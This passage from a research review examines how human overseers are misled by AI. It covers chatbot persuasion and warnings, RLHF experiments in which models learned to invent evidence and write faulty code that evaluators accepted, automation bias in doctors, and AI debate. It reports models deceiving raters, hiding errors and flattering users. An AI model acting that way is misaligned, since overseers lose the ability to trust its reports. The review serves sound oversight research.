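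Results over longer periods vary. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which a single inoculation still protected people weeks later, and others in which the benefits of media-literacy teaching wore off without reinforcement. It also cites a field experiment in India in which an hour of in-person media-literacy training did not measurably improve people's ability to identify misinformation. Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* summarizes five experiments, with 11,759 participants, on how long inoculation lasts. It reports that follow-up sessions to strengthen people's memory of the training extended the benefit. If people lose protection mainly by forgetting, a single course at the start of an overseer's job is unlikely to be enough.

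### Warnings about chatbots

Short warnings have had larger effects against chatbots than inoculation usually has against false news. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some participants a paragraph explaining that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that a model instructed to persuade or manipulate may present information selectively. In one experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with a model. In another, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions. The model argued against participants' existing views unless they started near the middle of the scale.

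The warning reduced the change in people's views by about 48%, or only about 2 points on a 100-point scale. In the second experiment, telling people which side the model would take had no detectable additional effect. The true percentage may be higher than 48%, because people who give an extreme answer tend to give a more moderate one the second time, even if nobody tries to persuade them, and this drift counted as persuasion in both groups.

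People's general trust in AI fell by only 0.8 points out of 100, which could be due to chance. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warning did not make people suspicious of AI in general. But these political questions have reasonable arguments on both sides, so the experiments can't show whether the warning improved people's judgment or only made them harder to persuade. The paper has not yet gone through peer review.

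*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested disclosure, which is a warning about one particular chatbot. In the study, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that represented a campaign for some policy. The chatbot was instructed to persuade them with facts and evidence and not to reveal that goal. People who received no disclosure moved 12.6 points towards the campaign's position, and those who saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated moved 13.1 points. A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose, and moved 6.3 points.

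The label probably failed because it told people something they already knew. In every group, 98% or 99% said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI chatbot. People who had read the instructions reported arguing back more in their minds and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but were not clearly angrier. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't say which part of the disclosure mattered, because the third group saw three things at once: the chatbot's aim, its method and the order to conceal. Whoever runs the chatbot must also be willing to disclose these honestly, and a manipulator has no reason to do so.

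### A warning that changed little

Another experiment seems to contradict these results. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, then had an AI system argue against it with evidence. In the standard version, belief fell by 10.9 points from an average of 80.5 out of 100. In another version, the researchers told 132 participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and their belief fell by 9.1 points. The difference between the two versions could easily be due to chance.

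The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the effect. It could therefore have missed the warning weakening persuasion by a quarter. A cut as large as those in the two political studies is less likely. Costello and colleagues estimated a probability of at most 3% that the warning removed more than half of the effect. So the small sample probably doesn't explain the whole conflict.

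The wording may explain some of the difference. Someone can be open about wanting to change a person's mind and still be fair, like a doctor who urges a patient to stop smoking. Participants in the political experiments were warned that the AI might be one-sided, or that it had orders to conceal its purpose, and both are reasons to doubt what it says. The explanation that the conspiracy believers had already guessed the AI's aim is less convincing, because disclosure still affected the British participants, who knew they were talking to a campaign for the policy.

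Another possible explanation is that the AI had a stronger case against the conspiracy theories. When Costello and colleagues told it to persuade people without using evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points, so most of the effect depended on the evidence. If a warning makes people examine arguments more closely, a well-supported case should remain persuasive and a one-sided case should become less so, as the elaboration likelihood model predicts. Warnings would then improve discernment. Orchinik and Rand say that their warning may work differently on factual beliefs such as conspiracy theories. To find out, researchers would need to randomly assign both whether people see a warning and whether the AI argues for something true or false.

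Good thinkers may also change their minds most when the AI is right. Costello and colleagues reanalyzed data from an earlier experiment on conspiracy beliefs, in which participants also answered a questionnaire on actively open-minded thinking. The AI reduced belief by a further 3.7 points for each standard deviation higher that people scored. Participants answered the questionnaire about 12 days after the conversation, so being persuaded might have led some to describe themselves as more open-minded. Still, the result is a reason not to treat resistance to a chatbot as a measure of good judgment.

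### Live warnings and playing the model

People may forget an advance warning by the time they need it. To compare advance and live warnings, Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people use a chatbot to plan a trip and research a presentation. The chatbot sometimes manipulated them, for example by flattering them, favouring a brand or claiming to have human feelings. Two groups learned about such tactics beforehand, two were warned by a separate program when it detected a tactic during the conversation, and a fifth had no help. Within each pair, one group also had to write responses to prompts.

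Without help, people followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. Live warnings that didn't require a response reduced this to 53.7%, and were the only version that clearly worked. When the live warnings required a response, people followed 63.0%, which was not reliably different from either figure. Each group had only about 30 people, too few to rule out a moderate benefit from the advance lessons.

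The live warnings worked without making people better at recognizing manipulation. Participants could flag suspicious replies, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one, and the groups did not differ much. People who were less susceptible to misinformation flagged more manipulative replies (a correlation of 0.19) but followed the recommendations about as often as others. If skill at judging false news partly reflects ability, this suggests that ability helps people notice a chatbot's tactics more than it helps them resist. However, the study was small and this analysis was exploratory. Live warnings also require a monitoring program that can detect the manipulation, which may be hard to build if the AI system is more capable than the monitor.

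In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tried a more active lesson, a game in which the player acts as a language model in training. The player first predicts the next word of a text and sees how stereotypes in the text lead to biased predictions. Next, the player answers questions by imitating sample answers, and produces persuasive messages about losing weight. In the last stage, the player tries to pick which of two acceptable answers scores higher with a reward model, a program that stands in for human raters. This stage is a simple version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it shows players how training can make a model persuasive.

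About half of 274 Americans played the game, and the rest watched a video on the history of AI. Each then talked to a chatbot that asked for a donation to a children's charity, tried to get money for no stated purpose, or recommended particular hotels. People who had played the game had 42% lower odds of being persuaded. For example, if the chatbots persuaded half of the untrained people, they would persuade about 37% of the trained ones. This evidence is weak, because the true reduction could plausibly be anything from 4% to 65%. The game also seems to have made people less likely to give to the charity, so it may have increased their resistance to persuasion in general. Among those who did pay, trained people gave more to the charity than untrained people and less to the chatbot with no stated purpose, but these groups were small.

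### Training and ability on one scale

By a rough comparison, a short inoculation lesson makes slightly less difference than one standard deviation of cognitive reflection. In Pennycook and Rand's studies, people one standard deviation above average in reflection were about 0.22 to 0.27 standard deviations better at telling true headlines from false. Inoculation improved sharing discernment by 0.18 standard deviations. But these figures come from different people and different measures, and deciding what to share differs from deciding what to believe.

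Jaidka and colleagues measured both influences in one experiment, run in the United States, India and Singapore. Participants judged real photographs, some with false captions. One photograph of a 2020 parade in Ohio had a caption claiming that more than 200,000 Amish people had registered to vote for Trump in Pennsylvania in 2024. Some participants received only links to sources, some read an explanation, and some talked to a chatbot that led them through five steps for checking the claim. A control group received no correction.

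The next table shows the results for the chatbot and cognitive reflection, converted to standard deviations. The figures for reflection are approximate and are adjusted for age, gender and income, and also for political views in the United States and India. Higher discernment is better, and a negative number for sharing means less willingness to share false items.

| Country | Discernment: one SD more reflection | Discernment: chatbot | Sharing: one SD more reflection | Sharing: chatbot |
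|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +0.23 | +0.10 | −0.29 | −0.11 |
| India | +0.11 | +0.09 | −0.22 | −0.14 |
| Singapore | +0.12 | +0.12 | −0.26 | −0.16 |

In the United States, scoring one standard deviation higher on reflection went with a gain in discernment more than twice as large as the chatbot's. In the other two countries, the two gains were about equal. The chatbot's effect on discernment was statistically significant only when the three countries were combined. In all three, reflection went with a larger reduction in sharing than the chatbot did. However, the sharing measure covers only false items, and Pennycook and Rand found that reflective people were also less willing to share most true ones.

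This comparison favors the chatbot in one way, because it had just told people the answers to some of the questions. It may also understate reflection's effect. The average score was between 0.14 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the test probably did little to separate people near the bottom. But some of reflection's apparent effect may come from knowledge or from paying attention to the survey, because the researchers assigned the chatbot at random but could not assign reflection. The chatbot also gave corrections instead of inoculation, so an inoculation game might compare differently.

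The chatbot's advantage had disappeared a week later. People who had used it may even have got worse relative to the control group, although that result fell just short of statistical significance. In India the decline was about as large for claims that the chatbot had never discussed. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people for a month and found a similar pattern. Their accuracy rose by 21% while an AI system helped them, but without help it was 15.3% lower in the fourth week than at the start. Relying on the system for answers may have given them less practice at checking claims themselves. Cognitive reflection should fade much less over a week, so the comparison favours ability more as time passes.

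Warnings about chatbots seem to have a larger effect than need for cognition. The warnings halved persuasion, while in experiments by Jones and colleagues, each standard deviation of need for cognition lowered a misleading adviser's chance of success by only about 4 percentage points. But need for cognition is a poor substitute for a test of ability, and halving persuasion helps only when the chatbot is wrong. A warning that made people half as responsive to every AI system would reduce the influence of good advice as much as bad.

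### Whether able people gain more from training

Training could help less able people most, by giving them a rule they would not have thought of, or it could help able people most, because they are better at applying the rule. The little evidence available leans towards the second. In the pyramid scheme experiment, a reminder to think about the odds seemed to help only people with higher ability or more education. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite a study in which 373 people judged how likely psychiatric patients were to become violent. Three methods of forcing people to think before accepting an AI system's recommendation failed to reduce the recommendation's influence, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

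The experiments on accuracy prompts support the same conclusion. Prompts improved sharing decisions among the two-thirds of participants who passed at least half of the attention checks, and had no detectable effect on the rest. However, people who don't read a prompt would not be expected to benefit from it, and attention is different from intelligence. The researchers also measured attention after giving the prompts, which makes the comparison less reliable.

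Jaidka and colleagues could have used data from their three-country experiment to test whether reflective people gained more from the chatbot, but they report only the separate effects of reflection and the chatbot. The test would probably have been inconclusive, because the main comparison between the chatbot and the control group involved about 2,200 people. Even if the more reflective half had gained twice as much from the chatbot as the less reflective half, the experiment would have needed roughly 30,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

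## Expert evaluators and misleading answers from language models

Lessons and warnings have to work against models that developers have already trained to win people's approval, which is a convenient sign that an answer is useful. But people also approve of wrong answers that look right, so this training can make a model more misleading. Skilled evaluators should reduce this effect if they can tell a correct answer from a convincing one.

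### How mistakes by raters become profitable

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three steps. First, people rate a language model's answers or pick the better of two. Second, developers train a reward model to predict these judgments, because it would cost too much to have a person rate every answer produced during training. Third, the language model produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

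The reward model learns whatever predicts the ratings, including the raters' mistakes. Random mistakes, such as clicking the wrong button, mostly cancel out over thousands of ratings, but the language model can raise its score by exploiting mistakes that many raters make in the same direction.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model answers half its questions correctly, and that raters approve 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, or 60% overall. If it adds a quotation to every answer, real or made up, raters approve 85% of the right answers and 65% of the wrong ones, or 75% overall. If it instead learned to answer 60% of the questions correctly, approval would rise only to 64%. Training on these ratings would therefore reinforce adding quotations much more than learning correct answers. If raters checked the quotations and approved only 30% of the wrong answers that included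 them, overall approval would fall below the 60% the model received without quotations.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* points out that in many examples of misleading AI, human evaluators observe only part of what happened. For example, a model that installs a program and hides the error messages may get a better rating than one that leaves them visible.

Raters make mistakes in consistent directions. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, wordy or sycophantic. A sycophantic answer tells users what they want to hear, for example by agreeing with an opinion they just expressed. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that people sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

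Sycophancy exploits raters' myside bias, because a model that can tell which side a user is on can agree with everyone. If the model gave everyone the same answer about gun control, some raters would mark it up for agreeing with them and others would mark it down, so their biases would partly cancel. Using more intelligent raters would probably not solve this problem, since Stanovich and West found that students with higher cognitive ability showed about as much myside bias as others. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model too flattering, and said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed.

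### Wen and colleagues' experiment

Wen and colleagues (ICLR, a machine-learning conference, 2025) tested whether RLHF unintentionally makes models better at misleading people. In the reading task, a small language model answered a two-option question about a passage of roughly 3,700 words and argued for its answer. In the programming task, another small model wrote a program to solve a problem. Several people with no time limit had agreed on the correct answers to the reading questions, and a correct program had to pass every test for its problem, 34 on average.

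The evaluators were fairly skilled. For the reading task, the researchers hired 45 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They kept 35 after a practice round, dropping people who were very inaccurate, especially those who blindly agreed with the model. For programming, they hired 20 people, mainly computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience, and kept 10. Readers had 3 minutes per question, while programmers had 10 minutes per program and could run their own tests. The researchers did not tell the evaluators whether they were judging a model from before or after RLHF.

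The researchers ran the reading experiment with two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of arguments about such passages, and the other on the general preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this rule to imitate the evaluators, who in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule's verdicts correlated with the evaluators' at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between evaluators (0.63).

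| Task | Wrong answers accepted: before RLHF | After RLHF | All verdicts mistaken: before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The paper's headline figures of 24.1% and 18.3% are the percentage-point increases in the rate of accepting wrong answers in the first and last rows. In relative terms, both rates rose by about 60%.

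RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy. In programming, evaluators' approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points after RLHF and their error rate rose by 14.4 points, so nearly all the extra approvals were errors. If evaluators had only become more lenient, they would have accepted more correct programs too. In the reading task with the task-specific reward, their judgments after RLHF were less accurate than chance.

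Before RLHF, evaluators could often spot the reading model's errors because it contradicted itself or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, it argued more consistently, and its invented evidence was more convincing. For example, fabricated economic statistics persuaded one evaluator that the model's answer about the effects of open-access publishing was right. Programs were also harder to read after RLHF, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. One program passed all four of an evaluator's tests, which left the evaluator certain it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the official tests.

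Lack of effort doesn't explain the results. Readers used the full three minutes on answers from the model both before and after RLHF, and programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests. A few gullible people don't explain the results either, because error rates rose for more than 70% of the readers and for nine of the ten programmers.

Evaluators' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. After the model's RLHF training, readers more often said they were 100% sure that a wrong answer was right. Programmers who accepted faulty programs were more often 75% sure, perhaps because they knew the problems were hard. These figures are preliminary, since the payment scheme discouraged people from saying they were unsure. Wen and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they did not compare more and less capable evaluators.

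### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that much of the effect may come from faults in the training setup. They had planned to build on the experiment, but became suspicious when their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues found in the original code that the reward model for the reading task was not given the story. It scored each argument using only the question and the two possible answers, so it could reward an argument for sounding convincing but could not check it against the story. The language model was given only the beginning of each story, about a tenth of the average story's length. When Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, it classified 88.6% of the shortened training stories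 and 86.4% of the shortened validation stories as lacking enough information to settle the question, so in most cases the language model could only guess an answer and argue for it.

Chandna and colleagues corrected one of the three setups, the reading task with the general reward model. They gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer language model that could read longer texts, and had it reason before answering instead of afterwards. They also rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% before RLHF to 72% after, whereas in the original study it went from about 52% to about 50%.

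The full stories account for much of this gain, but not necessarily for the whole difference from the original result. When the critics shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, and the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The newer model or the new instructions must therefore have been enough to remove that pattern, but the critics could not say which.

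They found milder problems in the programming task. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and the model had to keep its programs brief, which may have encouraged dense code that was hard for evaluators to read. They did not rerun this task, but said they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. They also did not correct the reading setup that used the task-specific reward or repeat any of the human evaluations.

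Wen and colleagues replied that they had made the reward models flawed on purpose, to represent human raters who don't have time to check a long article. They still call the result unintended because they did not tell the models to deceive, train them on examples of deception or explicitly reward it. They also said that shortening texts is common practice, and that smaller companies may not be able to afford training on long ones. The critics point out that the paper never mentions these features. They add that judges in the earlier research that inspired the design had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

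The critics give no reason to doubt that evaluators accepted more wrong answers after RLHF. But they weaken the claim that standard training has this effect, so the 24-point increase is a poor estimate of the effect in commercial models. Their criticism weakens the programming result less, but that result comes from only ten evaluators. Both sides accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead people.

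The two sets of results are also compatible, because accuracy improved when the reward model had the information to check the answer, and persuasiveness when it didn't. In another experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correctness instead of approval, and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often.

The missing story also has a real-world parallel, since people who oversee an AI system working on an unsolved problem have no answer key and may not understand all the evidence. But a very capable system would often know the right answer, unlike a small model that had seen a tenth of the story, and honesty might be its easiest way to win approval. The experiment can't show which of these factors would matter more.

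### Radiologists and wrong diagnoses

Doctors have much more expertise than the evaluators in these experiments, and several recent trials have tested how they respond to wrong advice. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases from short descriptions and scans. The radiologists averaged almost 14 years of medical experience. A control group worked without a language model, and the other groups saw GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three formats.

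The table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model. For the list, the model's diagnosis is the first one on it. The ranges show how the rate varied with whether the model's explanation was right or wrong.

| Format | Agreed when the model was right | Agreed when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |
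| List of five possible diagnoses | 75–88% | 63–80% |

Radiologists who saw a language model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group. The other two formats had no clear benefit. Spitzer and colleagues think that specialists can check a chain of reasoning, while a list of five diagnoses makes it easy to forget others.

This gives some support to the idea that experts can use their knowledge to catch a model's mistakes, but the evidence is thin. The model was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format, and not always in the same ones. When the researchers looked only at cases the model got right in every format or wrong in every format, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer statistically significant. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that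 explanations do not consistently stop doctors from following bad advice and sometimes increase their trust in it.

The model alone was also more accurate than any of the groups of radiologists, so the radiologists who saw its advice must have introduced more errors than they corrected on these cases. Overseers can do harm by rejecting good answers as well as by accepting bad ones.

### Does more expertise help?

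In Spitzer and colleagues' trial, the effects on accuracy were broadly similar for radiologists with more and less experience, and for specialists judging cases in their own field. But overall accuracy combines responses to good and bad advice, so it doesn't directly measure resistance to bad advice.

An older study by Dratsch and colleagues tested that more directly. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. They believed a new AI product was suggesting ratings, but the researchers had written the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

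| Experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When given wrong suggestions, the most experienced radiologists resisted them more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still got more than half of the mammograms wrong. The groups did about equally well when the suggestions were right, so a test with only correct suggestions would not have revealed the difference. The study compared radiologists by experience, not intelligence. Very experienced radiologists have seen thousands more mammograms than beginners, and the study can't show whether a more intelligent beginner would have done any better.

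The *Cognitive reshaping* review also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often than others do. It describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong recommendations made them less accurate than they were with no AI. This is stronger evidence of harm than a difference in accuracy between good and bad advice, because good advice could create that difference by raising accuracy even if bad advice did no harm.

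Experts can also be too reluctant to accept help. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports a study of AI image analysis in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. Experts were less likely than non-experts to correct a mistake after seeing a correct suggestion from the AI, and more likely to abandon a correct diagnosis even though the AI agreed with it. Some of experts' resistance to bad advice may therefore come from a general unwillingness to follow advice rather than from better judgement.

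Expertise may also matter less when a model performs better than any of its users. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 28 doctors diagnosed five patients with rare blood diseases. Specialists did better than non-specialists at first, but after the doctors saw a language model's suggestions, their performance did not differ significantly across the four levels of experience. With only seven doctors at each level, the study could easily have missed moderate differences. If the gap did close, that is good for patients when the model is right, but it also suggests that specialists added little to what the model had already given everyone.

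### Knowledge, time and trust

An expert may accept a wrong answer because they don't know enough to reject it, don't have time to check it, or trust the model more than they should. These causes have different remedies, so it would help to know how much each cause contributes.

People who give the same wrong answer as an AI may be deferring to it, or they may lack the knowledge to answer correctly. To separate the two, researchers need to know how often people make the same mistake without seeing the AI's answer. Suppose, hypothetically, that when an AI suggests a wrong diagnosis, physicians give the same diagnosis in 60% of cases if they can see the suggestion and in 40% if they can't. The physicians would then have made about two-thirds of the mistakes that look like deference anyway.

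The remaining 20 points are a rough measure of the AI's influence. If the suggestion never steers a physician away from a wrong diagnosis, it misleads a third of the physicians who would otherwise have avoided that mistake (20 ÷ 60). A trial that shows every physician the suggestion can't separate the errors it causes from the errors physicians would have made anyway.

Lack of time was probably the main problem in Wen and colleagues' reading task. Evaluators had three minutes, enough to read about a fifth of the passage at 240 words a minute, while the people who set the correct answers had as long as they needed. The task required patience more than unusual intelligence. But because every evaluator had the same limit, the study can't show how much a longer one would have helped. Programmers had more time, but they could find a fault by testing only if they thought to test for it, which takes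 knowledge as well as time.

Doctors can be misled even when they have more time. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians had 75 minutes for six written cases and could use conventional references. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult unaltered ChatGPT recommendations, and the rest could consult recommendations with serious errors planted in three of the cases.

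Physicians with the unaltered advice chose the correct leading diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those with the altered advice. The gap was 18.3 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The altered advice contained errors in only half the cases, so the gap in those cases would have been about 37 points if the groups did equally well on the rest. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on physicians who read the bad advice may have been even larger.

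The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show how far the bad advice lowered physicians' performance below their unaided level. It also had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the 20-hour course helped, though the course clearly did not make physicians immune to bad advice.

A later preprint, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, reports a trial of a way to correct misplaced trust. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training received six cases with ChatGPT recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, along with a green, amber or red signal for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other physicians, although the true benefit could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

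The signal evidently prompted some of these physicians to use knowledge they already had, or showed them where to look for what they needed. But it may also have given them knowledge they lacked, because it came from the average verdict of three other language models. It is therefore a less certain remedy for overseers of the most capable systems, who may have no equally capable models to consult, or only models that make the same mistakes.

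## How human judges are misled in AI debates

In AI debate, overseers can have a model argue against a copy of itself when they have no other model as capable. If Irving and colleagues are right that lying is harder than refuting a lie, human judges could supervise systems that know far more than they do.

### How a weak judge can catch a strong liar

Irving and colleagues use prime numbers to show how a debate could let a judge catch a false claim without checking all of it. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims that there are 169 primes up to 1,000. There are really 168, but the judge has no time to count them. Her opponent, Bob, asks her to split the total, and she says that 95 of the primes are below 500 and 74 are above. Bob has counted too, so he knows that the second figure is one too high. He challenges it, and Alice has to split that range in turn. If a total is wrong, at least one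 of its parts must be wrong too, so Bob always has a figure to challenge. After at most ten splits they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check that Alice's figures add up and whether that number is prime.

People are less reliable than the judge in this example. Someone who was already sure that there were 169 primes might distrust Bob's objections, and someone who lost track after five splits couldn't say who had won. Intelligence should help a judge keep track, but the research on myside bias suggests that it does little to make people more willing to change their beliefs. Bob's job is also hard, because he must know which half contains the lie. Irving and colleagues therefore want the debaters to be about equally strong, since a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob couldn't refute.

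### Debates about stories

Early experiments let debaters study a text that the judge had little or no time to read. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) had people who knew a passage write one argument for the right answer to a question and one for a wrong answer. Reading both arguments did not help the judges. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments, but judges still did about as well without the arguments as with them.

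In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Julian Michael and colleagues suggest reasons for these failures. Parrish's judges could skim the passage for 90 seconds, and may have learned more from that than from the debaters. They also couldn't ask questions, and the debaters knew that nobody would challenge their last statement.

In their own experiment, Michael and colleagues let judges ask questions and continue a debate for as long as they liked, with a small penalty to their score. The 19 participants, mostly members of New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. The debaters read a science-fiction story, while the judge saw only their arguments and short, verified quotations. For comparison, judges also questioned a single adviser, who argued for the right answer in half the sessions and a wrong one in the rest.

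With human debaters, judges chose correctly 84% of the time, compared with 74% with a single human adviser. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, the figures were 78% and 80%, so debate had no clear benefit. As a single adviser, GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were more accurate when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). This is weak evidence about current models, which have out-argued champion debaters.

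A later experiment with language models as debaters was more successful. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Akbir Khan et al., 2024) also used hard reading questions. Its non-expert human judges reached up to 88% accuracy, according to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka et al., 2025).

Michael and colleagues reviewed the wrong verdicts from their sessions with human debaters and human advisers, about 25 from each type of session, and noted the cause or causes of each.

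| Cause of the wrong verdict | Debates | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Honest side failed to use important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 38% | 20% |
| Dishonest side played on a false intuition | 29% | 24% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Judge misread the question | 17% | 4% |
| Rhetoric or style persuaded the judge | 8% | 8% |
| Judge couldn't get key evidence out of a dishonest adviser | – | 52% |

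More intelligent judges would probably misread fewer questions and miss fewer arguments. But judges needed only patience to avoid some of these mistakes. In a third of the wrong debate verdicts, the judge stopped after one round or immediately after switching sides, so the honest debater had no chance to reply. In nearly half of the wrong verdicts, the honest debater had left out something important, which a more intelligent judge could have discovered only by asking the right question.

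### Better and worse judges

Some judges did much better than others. The best two were right in all 36 of the debates they judged, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. Part of this is luck, since some people will have a good run in any small set of debates. Michael and colleagues fitted a statistical model that separates skill from luck. By its estimates, a judge one standard deviation above average would be right in about 90% of human debates, and a judge one standard deviation below average in about 79%. With a single human adviser, the same two judges would be right about 86% and 60% of the time.

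These are rough figures from a small group, but they suggest that debate narrows the gap between good and bad judges. This makes sense if the opponent points out errors that a judge would otherwise have to find alone. If debate does narrow the gap, improving judges' skill would help less in a debate than with a single adviser.

The study doesn't show why some judges did better than others. It reports no test of intelligence, and it had no group of novices for comparison, because nearly all the judges had experience of formal argument and learned the right answer after every session. It also can't show whether knowing the subject helps, because the researchers chose invented stories so that judges would start out knowing nothing about them, and in 91% of debates judges initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

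### Judges who already have an opinion

Few people have strong opinions about an unfamiliar science-fiction story, so Rahman and colleagues tested debate on a topic where judges do, COVID-19. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics to assess factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o, which had access to relevant sources, either debated itself for three rounds or acted as a single adviser that was right about half the time.

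Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a single adviser went from 61.4% to 60.0%. The next table shows how often judges abandoned their first answer. The single-adviser rows include only sessions in which the adviser argued against that answer. The debate rows are calculated from the changes Rahman and colleagues report.

| Judges | Setting | Abandoned a right answer | Abandoned a wrong answer |
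|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Single adviser | 61% | 78% |
| Mainstream | Debate | 13% | 43% |
| Sceptical | Single adviser | 39% | 72% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 17% | 46% |

One side argued for a wrong answer in every debate, yet judges gave up far fewer right answers than when a single adviser argued against those answers. Hearing both sides also made judges less likely to give up wrong answers, but this effect was smaller. This is the best evidence here that an opponent helps people see through a false argument.

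After a debate, mainstream judges (71.1%) and sceptics (69.0%) did about equally well. Compared with a single adviser, debate seemed to help mainstream judges more than it helped sceptics, but Rahman and colleagues' test of this difference was inconclusive (p = 0.13). The experiment also had no group without firm views, so it can't show whether impartial judges do better than partisan ones.

Judges' initial confidence may matter more than which side they started on. After a debate, judges who had been wrong but unsure switched to the right answer 62% of the time, compared with 33% for those who had been wrong and very confident. This comparison is only suggestive, because Rahman and colleagues were comparing debate with a single adviser at each level of confidence, rather than testing the effect of confidence itself. But it fits the idea that people examine arguments less strictly once they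 have taken a side.

### Rhetoric in front of a judge

Having debaters oppose each other doesn't fully protect judges from rhetoric. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026), language models debated who was guilty in four detective stories, with one side accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most versions, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to use fallacies, needless jargon, extra length or anchoring on an early piece of information. Neither side could invent evidence. Each of 369 people recruited online then judged one debate.

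The rewriting moved verdicts towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points, with a plausible range from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimated effects of the four tactics ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. The researchers had kept only speeches that swayed at least one of six AI judges and turned none of them against the manipulated side, so ordinary rhetoric might have less effect. But a debater trained to win would have reason to look for speeches like these.

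Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second, so overall they did little better than chance. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to speaking order. But that debater always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the stories where that debater spoke first may have been easier to solve.

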